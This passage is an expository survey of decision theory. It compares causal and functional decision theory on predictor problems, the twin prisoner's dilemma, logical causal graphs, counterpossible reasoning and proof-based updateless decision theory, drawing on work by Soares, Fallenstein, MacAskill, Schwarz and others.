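Being unpredictable protects a CDT agent from this scheme only if the seller can do no better than chance at guessing its choice. If she can guess correctly 55% of the time which box the buyer will choose, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. One of the boxes still looks to him worth at least 5 cents more than its price, but he loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it had lost in about 2.2 million rounds against people. A seller with a deterministic program's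 source code could predict it perfectly.

Some buyers could avoid the loss by tossing an unpredictable coin, since choosing a box at random earns $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin. It is at best indifferent, and an agent that breaks ties alphabetically never tosses it. The seller can also leave both boxes empty whenever she foresees a toss, but a buyer who thinks she probably foresaw one may then keep his money. She does better to watch him choose and empty the boxes if he tosses a coin. Tossing then causes a loss, so CDT recommends choosing a box deliberately, and he loses money as before.

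Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help a buyer who has no coin to flip, because buying box 1, buying box 2 and buying nothing each look wrong once he supposes he has chosen it. Letting him follow the policy he would have committed to on Monday prevents the certain loss of $0.20, but it doesn't help in a single sale with no earlier decision, because the prediction has already been made.

A more promising repair lets the buyer consider a range of probabilities for what is in each box, including some on which box 1 is probably empty and some on which box 2 is. He judges each act by the probabilities that are worst for it. Both purchases then look bad, so he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the probabilities. This repair keeps the intervention and changes how the agent handles uncertainty about the forecast, but an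 agent that always judges acts this way will also turn down some good bets.

A defender of CDT could give a separate reply to the Monday offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view on which a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is, even if the whole sequence does badly. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that CDT agents may see things differently before and after a prediction. But here the prediction comes before both choices, and nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify a change of view. This defence also doesn't apply to the single sale, which involves only one choice.

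### Evidence about the outcome

The agent's expectations about itself can also affect an intervention calculation when nobody has predicted what it will do. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* calls a choice exotic if the agent already has evidence about its outcome. In an example Stern credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random, break down the door and steal everything he can. An infallible crystal ball shows a householder that her door will be down tomorrow, and she must decide whether to kick it down herself.

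Suppose the burglary would cost her $10,000 and the kick would hurt her foot to the value of $10 (these figures are invented), and that nothing else could break the door. If she doesn't kick it, the burglar must be the one who breaks it. If she does, the broken door is no longer evidence of a burglary, whose probability stays at 1 in 1,000. Treating her act as an intervention and conditioning on the broken door gives

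kick: −$10 − 0.001 × $10,000 = −$20
don't kick: −$10,000.

The calculation favors kicking, even though a kick doesn't affect which house the burglar picks. The broken door is a common effect of the kick and the burglary, and learning that a common effect has occurred makes its causes correlated. Similarly, someone with food poisoning who learns that lunch was safe should suspect dinner more. Cutting the arrows into the act doesn't remove this correlation, because it comes from learning about the door, which is downstream of the act.

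The crystal ball is also evidence about what she will do. If she had thought there was a 1% chance that she would kick the door, seeing it broken should raise that chance to 91% and leave the probability of a burglary at about 9%.

Stern proposes that she treat the evidence as an intervention too. She replaces the equation for the door with "down", which cuts the arrows to the door from both the kick and the burglar. The probability of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whatever she does. Kicking is worth −$20 and not kicking −$10, so she leaves the door alone, as causal reasoning recommends.

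One objection is that Bayesians normally condition on exactly what they have learned, and she learned only that the door will be down. Stern answers that the rule is for deliberating and doesn't require her to believe that something unrelated to her and the burglar will break the door. He draws on Frank Ramsey's view that a deliberating agent should treat her choice as irrelevant to whatever she regards as settled. He takes no stand on whether leaving the door alone is right. He also notes that the rule can cut too much, since the evidence may depend on background facts that affect what the act would cause.

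An embedded agent that can predict part of its own future may have the kind of evidence a crystal ball would give. Stern thinks the rule also has everyday uses. For example, a smoker may know that her lungs are already black, while her statistical model has a variable only for their later state.

### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem combines a prediction with a bet on whether it was right. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal argues that the instability it creates has a sensible resolution. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The other box is empty. Before opening anything, the agent must bet. Betting that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

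| Plan | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the predictor forecast, "take both, bet wrong" beats "take one, bet right" by $50, and "take one, bet wrong" beats "take both, bet right" by $50. CDT therefore rejects both plans that bet on "right". Suppose the predictor is 80% accurate. An agent that expects to take one box values "take both, bet wrong" at $135 and "take one, bet wrong" at $75, so it switches to taking both. Once it expects to take both, "take both, bet wrong" is worth only $15, while "take one, bet wrong" is still worth $75, so it switches back.

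If the agent instead chooses one step at a time, it will bet on "right" after taking the boxes, because an 80% accurate predictor makes that bet worth $5 on average. It then carries out a plan that CDT rejected at the start.

Neal imagines a person going back and forth between two choices, with a display showing the current choice, a button that changes it, and a hidden timer that makes it final. The person presses the button whenever the other choice looks better, and so spends about half the time on each. The final choice then depends on exactly when the person last pressed the button, which could depend on a stray thought about dinner. A predictor that sorts people into categories would be right about such a person only half the time. The problem therefore can't arise as described unless the predictor simulates the person's thoughts in detail.

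In that case the person might be the simulation, as in Neal's account of a nearly perfect predictor. Since the real and simulated versions almost certainly choose the same plan, "take one, bet right" is worth close to $125. It is the only ratifiable plan, and no other can be worth more. CDT and EDT then agree on it, and the person has no reason to switch plans when it is time to bet. Neal doubts that any simulation could stay accurate while a person was wavering like this.

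His argument is convincing for people, but a program can waver predictably. A program that reverses its choice on every pass and stops after 1,000 passes returns the choice it started with, and anyone with its code can work this out. A program that simple isn't conscious, so it can't reason that it might be the simulated copy. But the predictor would still be running the same program, and the causal graphs used so far have no variable for what that program returns wherever it runs.

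## Can a causal graph represent two agents that run the same program?

A variable that represents a program's output wherever it runs matters most when another player runs the second copy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents run the same deterministic program, and each knows this. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating, and each cares only about its own payoff. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

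### Two cells that never occur

Rubin's notation U(a) assumes that one unit's result doesn't depend on what other units do. Here it does depend on that, so the potential outcome needs two arguments. Let U(a, b) be what the agent gets if it does a and its twin does b, with C for cooperating and D for defecting:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | U(C, C) = 2 | U(C, D) = 0 |
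| Agent defects | U(D, C) = 3 | U(D, D) = 1 |

CDT recommends defecting. If the twin cooperates with probability p whatever the agent does, then the agent can expect

cooperate: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
defect: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p. Soares and Fallenstein object that this argument relies on outcomes that cannot happen. Two copies of one deterministic program never do different things, so the outcomes (D, C) and (C, D) never occur. Each column of the table compares one of these impossible outcomes with a possible one, 3 with 2 on the left and 1 with 0 on the right. Without the impossible outcomes, the agent chooses between 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

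The two cells in which one machine defects and the other cooperates are impossible only as long as both machines run the program correctly. If a technician tampered with one machine, it could defect while the other cooperated, and it would get the payoff of 3. Soares and Fallenstein accept that someone who can reprogram one agent after the copying should make it defect. But any reasoning that leads an agent in the game to defect also leads its twin to defect, so the agent can't change one machine's action alone, as the technician can.

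One more piece of notation shows exactly where the two sides disagree. Let B(a) be what the twin would do if the agent did a. The agent's potential outcome is then

U(a) = U(a, B(a)).

A causal decision theorist says that B(C) = B(D), because nothing passes between the rooms. Soares and Fallenstein say that B(a) = a. If both agents in fact defect, everybody agrees that B(D) = D, and the dispute is only about B(C). An official who forced one agent to cooperate would see the other defect, but the agent can reply, as the one-boxer did, that nobody is going to overrule its choice.

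### Physical and logical graphs

MacDermott and colleagues draw the dilemma in two ways, depending on what it means to intervene on a policy. In their version, the agents' source code compiles into a policy, and the only way for an agent to find out what the policy does is to decide. On a physical reading, intervening on the agent's policy changes what the code compiles into on that agent's machine. The shared code is then a common cause:

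source code → agent's policy → agent's act → payoff
source code → twin's policy → twin's act → payoff

The operation do(agent's policy) deletes the arrow from the source code to the agent's policy. It doesn't affect the twin's act, which isn't downstream of the agent's policy, so an agent that intervenes on its policy defects. The same method led the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's forecast was downstream of its policy.

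On a logical reading, the intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere:

agent's policy → agent's act → payoff
agent's policy → twin's policy → twin's act → payoff

A policy of cooperating now yields 2 and a policy of defecting yields 1. MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories, and only agents that follow CDT or updateless CDT defect. Agents that follow either of the two evidential theories cooperate whichever graph they use, because cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperates.

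The arrow between the two policies is odd because the twin could draw the same graph with the arrow reversed, and in an ordinary causal graph the direction of an arrow doesn't depend on who draws it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead imagine the policies causing each other, but they choose to model the world from one agent's point of view. Another option is to give the shared computation its own node, with arrows to both agents.

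### Changing the code before the copying

A purely physical graph can also recommend cooperation if the intervention comes early enough. Let S be the program before the copying, and S₁ and S₂ the two copies:

S₁ := S
S₂ := S
A := the act that S₁ returns
B := the act that S₂ returns

Replacing S before it is copied changes both copies, and the agent gets 2 if the new program cooperates or 1 if it defects. This is an ordinary intervention that a programmer could carry out. After the copying, the agent can change only S₁, and the equation for S₂ still refers to the old S, so a CDT program rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied but not afterwards.

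An intervention is only a change to a set of equations, so an agent could still calculate do(S) after the copying. This would mean supposing that its past was different, and the agent would need some reason to act on that supposition when it can no longer change S. But if it did reason this way, it and its twin would both cooperate.

The method fails if the two programs don't come from a common original. *Decision theory* makes a related distinction between two kinds of agent. An agent that intervenes on its own inner workings cooperates only if those workings physically cause its opponent to cooperate. An agent that intervenes on the output of its algorithm also cooperates with an opponent that can't examine it, if the agent thinks it likely enough that both run the same algorithm.

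### Calculators with no shared history

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this kind of connection with two calculators both computing 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. A common cause might explain why calculators on Earth agree, since they share a distant history. But a calculator on the other side of the universe, built by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves, would also show 7336.

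Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case. For example, if a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, a different display would have led to a different note. A coincidence doesn't count, so if the calculators in Paris and Tokyo are both pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

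A graph with only physical causes has nothing to explain why the alien calculator agrees with ours. Neither influences the other and they have no common cause, so the causal Markov condition implies that their displays are independent. For someone who hasn't done the sum, they aren't. Suppose she can't remember whether to carry a 1, and thinks the answer is equally likely to be 7336 or 7326. She also thinks that each calculator shows the right one of these 99% of the time and the wrong one otherwise. (These figures are invented.) At first she gives a probability of 50% to the alien calculator showing 7336. Once she sees 7336 on her own, that becomes

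0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 98%.

Adding a node T for the true sum, with an arrow to each display, solves the problem. If x and y are the two displays, then

P(x, y) = Σ_t P(t) × P(x | t) × P(y | t),

and the displays are independent given T.

A critic could reply that the condition was never meant to apply to a person's beliefs. As Stern explained about smoking and cancer, it is plausible for objective chances but not for the beliefs of someone who is unsure what the chances are. The keys and the wiring determine what each calculator shows, so a person who knew both and could do the arithmetic would find no correlation left to explain. This is true, but a deliberating agent is like a person who hasn't done the sum. It may know every line of its code without yet knowing what the code returns. Until it finds out, its beliefs about its own act and its twin's act are correlated, and if the two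 programs have separate origins, no physical event explains that correlation.

### FDT's equation

Yudkowsky and Soares put such a node in the agent's model and apply Pearl's operator to it. In slightly simplified notation, their definition of FDT is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E[U | do(F(P, G, x) = a)].

P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of how variables depend on one another, including variables that stand for the results of calculations. The agent's observations are x, its utility is U, and a ranges over the acts it could take. F(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model that represents the procedure's output on inputs P, G and x. The agent sets this variable to each act in turn, and the expression on the left is the act with the best result. The model therefore contains a variable that refers to the whole model. Quining again makes this self-reference possible,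 and it causes no trouble because the agent doesn't need to know the variable's value in advance.

CDT sets the physical act instead, and conditions on x. FDT uses x only to select which variable to set, which makes it updateless.

For the twins, G has arrows from F to both acts. Setting F to C makes both agents cooperate and yields 2, while setting it to D makes both defect and yields 1. Pearl's standard do-operator replaces only the equation for F, so the equations that set each twin's act to F's output stay in place. A causal graph can therefore represent two agents that run the same program, as long as someone supplies the right G.

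Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally have used an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and gives the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so they require the graph G to include the mathematical dependencies, just as CDT requires a graph of the causal dependencies.

How this works depends heavily on where the arrows go. Yudkowsky and Soares formalise the smoking lesion by supposing that the lesion makes people like smoking. There are then two possible utility functions, each with its own procedure, and the lesion determines which procedure controls the act. An agent running the smoking-lover's procedure sets the procedure's output to "smoke" and finds that the probability p of having the lesion doesn't change. Smoking is worth $1,000 in their version, so she expects to gain p × $1,000 and smokes. They admit that this is contrived, because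 she has to choose without knowing her own tastes, and they recommend that philosophers give up the example.

### Drawing the logical arrows

Nobody has a rule for drawing G. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same difficulty for a graphical version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A graphical UDT agent sets the node for its algorithm to each possible policy, works out the consequences through the graph, and adopts the best policy. Applying CDT already requires identifying the agent's act among the transistors, while applying graphical UDT requires identifying the agent's algorithm there and everywhere else it runs.

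A twin's code may be written in a different programming language or deliberately disguised. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. An agent need not decide every case, and Soares and Fallenstein note that something vaguely similar is possible in certain restricted settings. But anyone who wants to hide a copy can look for a case that is hard to decide.

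Even an undisguised twin has slightly different inputs, such as different wallpaper in its room. Its x therefore differs from the agent's, and the equation has a separate variable for each x. The reason for cooperating seems no weaker, but G now needs arrows between the procedure's outputs for different inputs. Schwarz asks a related question in his 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*. If FDT gave a different answer to one decision problem, would its answers to other problems stay the same? If not, FDT may sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

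Other opponents are not copies at all. Soares and Fallenstein consider one that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Let X be 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2:

A := F
B := F if X = 1, and the opposite of F if X = 0

Intervening on F gives

E[U | do(F=C)] = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
E[U | do(F=D)] = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

Cooperating is still better, as it is whenever the opponent's choice matches the agent's more than 75% of the time. An agent that looked only for exact copies of itself would have missed this opponent and defected.

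But an opponent running an unrelated program might match the agent just as often because both programs' makers sell mostly cooperative software. The graph would then have no arrow from F to that opponent, and the agent would score 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. A record of past games doesn't distinguish the two opponents. Other opponents fall between these cases, such as one that acts on an imperfect model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein say that a satisfactory theory must cover every algorithm that correlates with the agent's, and that this seems difficult.

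### Is there a fact about which program is running?

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there can be a theory of when two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different algorithms if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which reading is right. If he is right, then whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT recommends, depends on how we choose to read the predictor's symbols.

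A commenter under the essay replies that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other, and that it doesn't matter whether we call them the same. If a simulation of the agent says "deux boîtes" when the agent says "two boxes", the agent can still see what follows from each answer. This seems right for MacAskill's example. With T for the sum again, the displays are

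X := T
Y := −T,

and these equations hold however people in either country interpret the minus sign. A graph needs to show how the two outputs vary together, and it can do that without a verdict on whether they are the same algorithm.

MacAskill's broader worry is harder to answer. On most accounts of what it takes for a physical system to run a program, very many systems run very many programs, because there are many ways to map physical states onto computational ones. If part of the US economy happened to be isomorphic to FDT's algorithm, an agent that imagined the algorithm giving a different output would also have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with its choice. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft, agrees that a successful account must avoid this consequence and calls it one of the main obstacles. He still thinks there must be facts about which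 computations are running, because he needs them for other purposes, such as saying whether an organism is suffering.

MacAskill also points out that a predictor need not run anything like the agent's algorithm. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. FDT would then presumably recommend taking both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a main reason for adopting FDT. Several commenters think this result is correct, as Neal did for his categories. Demski imagines that 10% of Scots grew up with a particular fairy tale, which is part of why a certain Scot takes both boxes. If that Scot imagines taking one box, perhaps he should imagine the others who grew up with the tale doing so too, which would slightly change the statistics that the predictor uses. It is hard to say which connections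 like this should get arrows in a causal graph.

In a related objection, MacAskill supposes that a physical process, similar to the lesion, makes people take one box and also puts money in it. Under FDT this is a mere correlation, so the agent should take both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone examines the process, works out what the agent will do and fills the box accordingly. Under FDT the agent should then presumably take one box. MacAskill imagines a series of cases in which this person understands less and less of what they are doing, and finds it implausible that a tiny difference somewhere along the series should reverse the advice.

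Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has sudden switches, since the best act changes as soon as one value overtakes another. But the values themselves change gradually when a hotel raises its price until a guest prefers the one next door. If a logical arrow can only be present or absent, the value of taking one box jumps when the arrow is added or removed. The opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time is an intermediate case. As the match rate falls from 100% to 50%, the advantage of cooperating shrinks steadily and passes zero at 75%. Allowing arrows to vary in strength would therefore remove the jump, though someone would still have to specify how strong each arrow is.

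### Fathers and bombs

Schwarz describes a case in which the agent's procedure ran before the agent was born. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows having them would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children, and people who follow it end up with much worse lives than people who follow CDT.

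One commenter argues that the story is inconsistent because, if every father is certain to choose as his son does, each ancestor needs an earlier ancestor who made the same choice, and the line can never begin. Schwarz answers that the father's choice need only be a reliable guide to the son's, not a perfect one. He also sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT does better here.

MacAskill describes a choice between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases left a note saying that she put the bomb there because she predicted the agent would take the right box. FDT recommends the left box, because an agent with a policy of taking it saves $100 and almost never finds a bomb there. That policy is better unless burning to death is worse than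 losing $10²⁶. MacAskill replies that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one. Demski compares this to calling a bet irrational after losing it, when the odds were a trillion trillion to one in the gambler's favour.

In both cases, the agent ignores an observation, since the son knows that he exists and the other agent can see a bomb. Updateful FDT, which MacDermott and colleagues include in their comparison, uses a logical graph but takes observations into account. Under this theory, an agent still cooperates with its twin, but the son would presumably stay childless and the other agent would presumably pay the $100. These cases therefore count against FDT's updatelessness more than against its logical node.

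### Cooperating without a logical node

Schwarz thinks a designer can get cooperation more easily by changing what the agents want. Suppose each twin cares about the other's payoff as much as its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 to each, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 3. Cooperating is better by 1 whatever the other twin does, so CDT recommends it. Changing what agents want is sensible advice for someone building them, but it doesn't help an agent that is already selfish. Schwarz thinks a selfish twin should defect.

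He also denies that CDT involves imagining impossible things. He says that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine your decision procedure returning "one box", not returning "both boxes" while your hand does something else. That is a good answer for an agent on its own. With a twin, we also have to decide whether the twin's output changes too. If it doesn't, the two agents no longer run the same program in the imagined case. That is possible, but it contradicts the one thing the agent knows about its opponent.

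Schwarz asks why FDT agents couldn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This supposition is possible because some agents are of that kind. It would work against a predictor who had examined the agent, since the forecast depends on what kind of agent the predictor examined. For the twins, it returns the agent to the physical graph unless the agent also supposes that its twin is of the same kind.

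Another commenter under MacAskill's essay tries to recover FDT's advice from ordinary causal claims. The commenter supposes that you are building an agent and know which problem it will face. In Newcomb's problem, building it to take one box causes the predictor to fill the box, so under CDT you should build it that way. The commenter then defines the right act as whatever such an agent would do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you should make the twins cooperate if you build both. If aliens independently built the other twin, your decision has no effect on it, so by this definition you should defect.

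Some people object to the node itself. A commenter under *Decision theory* compares it to explaining why two plants are alike by calling both instances of a Platonic plant. One could instead relate the two physical processes directly. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept much of this, because they say they posit a logical object only to simplify the exposition and take no position on what such objects are. But relating the processes directly doesn't settle what the agent should hold fixed. For example, causal modellers sometimes draw a double-headed arrow between two variables with an unknown common cause, but do(A=a) deletes that arrow along with every other arrow into A.

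The forum post *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* looks for an alternative to FDT's logical suppositions, starting from the ambiguity of "I" when an agent asks, "What would happen if I took this action?" Its author admits that the proposal doesn't solve the problem of recognising which structures implement a given function, but points out that FDT has the same problem. For example, an FDT agent would have to notice its own procedure running inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells with simple rules that can carry out any computation.

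Yudkowsky and Soares consider another alternative, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision procedure, f, instead of its actual procedure, d. An agent can use f, but replacing this agent's procedure would not change the predictor's forecast, which is based on studying d, or the act of a twin that runs d. For those to change too, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts or runs d gets the answer that f would give. The agent is then again supposing that d returns something it does not return.

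## Can we reason about a program returning an output it does not return?

A deterministic program with a fixed input has only one possible output. If the program d returns "both boxes", then "d returns 'one box'" is necessarily false. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible a counterpossible. A logical counterfactual is the supposition that a fixed computation returns a different output, so it leads to counterpossibles.

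If 6288 + 1048 were 7326, then 7336 would equal 7326, because the sum is also 7336. Subtracting 7326 from both sides gives 10 = 0, and multiplying by 100,000 gives 1,000,000 = 0. An agent that reasons this way in Newcomb's problem can no longer tell a box containing $1,000,000 from an empty one. This is an example of the principle of explosion, by which every statement follows from a contradiction.

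Schwarz points out that mathematicians do reason this way to refute a claim. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. He says that if FDT's suppositions worked like that, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply that the opaque box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

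People seem able to suppose something impossible without concluding that every statement is true. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the unproved claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P = NP, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. That conditional would still seem right if somebody proved that P ≠ NP.

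### Surgery on a sum

Pearl's operation avoids the explosion. Let T be the sum, and X and Y the displays of two calculators:

T := 6288 + 1048
X := T
Y := T

If we replace the first equation with T := 7326, both displays show 7326. As with the $5 and $10 bills, removing the old equation prevents a contradiction. FDT relies on the same kind of replacement.

Now add a third calculator, which adds the two numbers in the opposite order and gets V. Either of these equations describes it correctly:

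V := T
V := 1048 + 6288

After the surgery, V is 7326 according to the first and 7336 according to the second. A fourth calculator computes 6289 + 1048. If it still shows 7337, adding 1 to one of the numbers has added 11 to the sum. If it shows 7327, the neighbouring sums should presumably change too, all the way down to 0 + 1048, which would equal 1038.

The five-and-ten problem also had two sets of equations that agreed about what actually happened. In that problem, one set described the mechanism that pays the agent, and an experimenter could have checked it by handing over the other bill. But here, nobody can make 6288 + 1048 equal 7326 to see what happens to 1048 + 6288. A technician can make a calculator show the wrong number, but that intervenes on X and does not change T.

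This question matters to an agent because a predictor might run a shortened version of the agent's code, or prove a theorem about what the code returns, instead of running it line by line. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would break if an algorithm returned something it doesn't return, and how that would affect other logical statements. They aren't sure these questions are meaningful.

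### Impossible worlds

David Lewis judges "if A were true, B would be true" by whether B is true in the most similar possible worlds where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the counterfactual is trivially true whatever B is. Suppose my program can't return "one box". Then "If my program had returned 'one box', I would be rich" and "If my program had returned 'one box', I would be poor" are both true, so an agent can't use such counterfactuals to rank its options.

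If we suppose that the agent's hand moves differently, Lewis can appeal to a small miracle. The problem arises only when we suppose that the program returns a different output.

Defenders of Lewis's view have to explain why some counterpossibles seem informative. For example, if one program could tell whether any two programs compute the same function, another could tell whether any given program ever halts. Neither program can exist, but a computer scientist can learn from the conditional how the two problems are related. In reply to an argument of this kind from computability theory, *The counterpossibles of science* says that people understand such claims by reasoning from the supposition to the conclusion while disregarding that the supposition is impossible. If so, the usefulness of a counterpossible doesn't show that it is more than trivially true.

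That may be a good defence of Lewis's semantics. But an agent has to choose, so it needs the method of reasoning more than it needs to know which sentences are true. It also needs to know where to stop, since a few more steps of valid reasoning lead to 1,000,000 = 0.

Other philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones. According to *Semantics for Counterpossibles*, the counterfactual "if A were true, B would be true" is true if some world where A and B both hold, possible or not, is closer to ours than any world where A holds without B. The mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer mistrusted the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. The closest worlds with a counterexample to the law are ones where Brouwer keeps his actual opinions, so on this account "If there were a counterexample to the law, Brouwer would have been right to mistrust it" is true, and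 the same sentence with "wrong" in place of "right" is false.

An agent could use an account like this only if somebody gives it the ordering of worlds. If the twins' program in fact defects, the closest impossible world where the agent's program returns "cooperate" might be one where the twin's program also returns "cooperate" and the agent gets 2, or one where the twin's program still returns "defect" and the agent gets 0. The truth condition works equally well with either ordering, so the modeller has to supply the same information that the arrows in a logical graph would have carried.

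Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, is more optimistic. He is a causal decision theorist, but he thinks that FDT's problem with counterpossibles is solvable and that most agents don't face it. Like Schwarz, he points out that I can suppose I am an agent with a different algorithm, which is possible. The supposition becomes impossible only if I am certain which function I run, and certain that I would still be running it whatever it returned. Hardly anyone is that certain. Kocurek imagines a person becoming so through years of therapy or a series of brain scans, but a program that can read its own source code can do so much more easily.

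Kocurek answers one of Schwarz's objections for such programs. Suppose an agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and the axioms imply that its procedure returns "defect". If the agent supposes that the procedure returns "cooperate" and stays certain of the axioms, it gives them probability 1 but gives probability 0 to the output "defect", which follows from them. Schwarz concludes that the agent's beliefs then violate the laws of probability. Kocurek replies that we should separate the agent's words "and" and "not" from the theorist's. Under the supposition, the agent may accept a sentence of the form "S and not S" in its own language. The theorist can still describe the agent's state of mind without contradiction, and the laws of probability hold in the theorist's language. He suggests treating a counterpossible as a temporary change in what the agent's terms mean.

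This seems to answer the objection about probability, but it does little to help the agent choose. If "+" had meant something else, calculators built to do ordinary addition would still show 7336, unless the agent reinterprets them as well. Kocurek grants that context decides which reinterpretations are reasonable, and that in a sense the problem remains.

### Searching for proofs

The first of the two attempts in the 2015 paper is the logical graph. The second needs no graph. The environment is itself a program, E(), which contains the agent, A(), so perhaps logic alone can work out what follows from each output. Proof-based updateless decision theory looks for such proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers:

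```
UDT(E, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst
        for each action a
            if PA proves "A() = a → E() = o", return a
    return the alphabetically first action
```

No computer could run this, because it requires an oracle that determines whether a proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept that, since they want to define the best action, not give a practical method for finding it.

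In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the outcomes from best to worst are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The algorithm first looks for a proof that either action yields 3 and finds none, because the twin would make the same choice. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2 and returns "cooperate". Nobody had to identify the twin or translate its code, because any proof about the payoff has to account for the twin wherever it appears.

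The algorithm also refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail, where updateless CDT paid. The possible outcomes are losses of $0, $100 million and $150 million. There is no proof that paying leads to a loss of $0, but there is one for refusing, because the blackmailer's forecast comes from the same algorithm and the blackmailer leaves alone any agent that would refuse.

This improves on a graph that somebody has to draw by hand, but it works only where PA can prove what each action leads to. That rules out environments with an element of chance, and possibly those with other agents searching for proofs about what this one will do.

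### A program that always returns Low

A more basic failure occurs even with a one-line program. Let A() be "return Low", where the options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it runs as follows.

1. It starts with the best outcome, 3, and asks whether PA proves "if A() = Med, then E() = 3".
2. PA can read the code, so it proves that A() = Low, and hence that A() is not Med.
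3. The sentence is therefore vacuously true, and PA proves it.
4. The algorithm returns Med.

Med yields 2, and High would have yielded 3. The algorithm recommends Med because it has proved that the program never chooses Med. If it had checked High first, it would have correctly recommended High, but a vacuous proof would have been enough for that recommendation too.

An ordinary intervention handles this case correctly. Replacing the call to A() inside the environment with High, Med and Low gives payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, respectively. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) considers a similar approach, in which one could look for proofs about what other programs would earn in the agent's place if the environment responds only to what the agent does. Benson-Tilsen ultimately reasons about the agent's own output in order to study agents that recognise copies of themselves by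 deduction. Replacing a single call would leave those copies unchanged.

The failure can arise for any program, however elaborate, if PA can prove that the program won't take some action. It is therefore not limited to a program that always returns Low. Perhaps that program has no options, and it is a mistake to ask which is best; Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

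### When the algorithm evaluates itself

The failure disappears when the program under evaluation is the algorithm itself. Soares and Fallenstein give the argument, which they credit to Benson-Tilsen.

Suppose PA could prove that the algorithm doesn't return some action a. Then PA could also prove, by the same vacuous reasoning as before, that returning a leads to the best outcome. The algorithm looks for proofs about the best outcome first, so it would find this proof, or one for an action it checks earlier, and return that action. If it returned a, PA would have proved a falsehood. If it returned some other action b, it would have a proof that b leads to the best outcome, and would therefore get that outcome. So either the algorithm gets the best outcome, or PA can't rule out any of its actions. In the second case, every consequence it proves is genuine.

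An agent's choice can depend on the order in which it searches for proofs. Benson-Tilsen studies agents that know their search order and pick the action with the highest payoff they have proved. Suppose such an agent faces the $5 and $10 bills. If it looks first for a proof that the five pays $5 and for a proof that the ten pays $0, it takes the five, by Benson-Tilsen's theorem. If it looks first for a proof that each bill pays $10, it takes the ten. Starting with the best possible outcome for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are.

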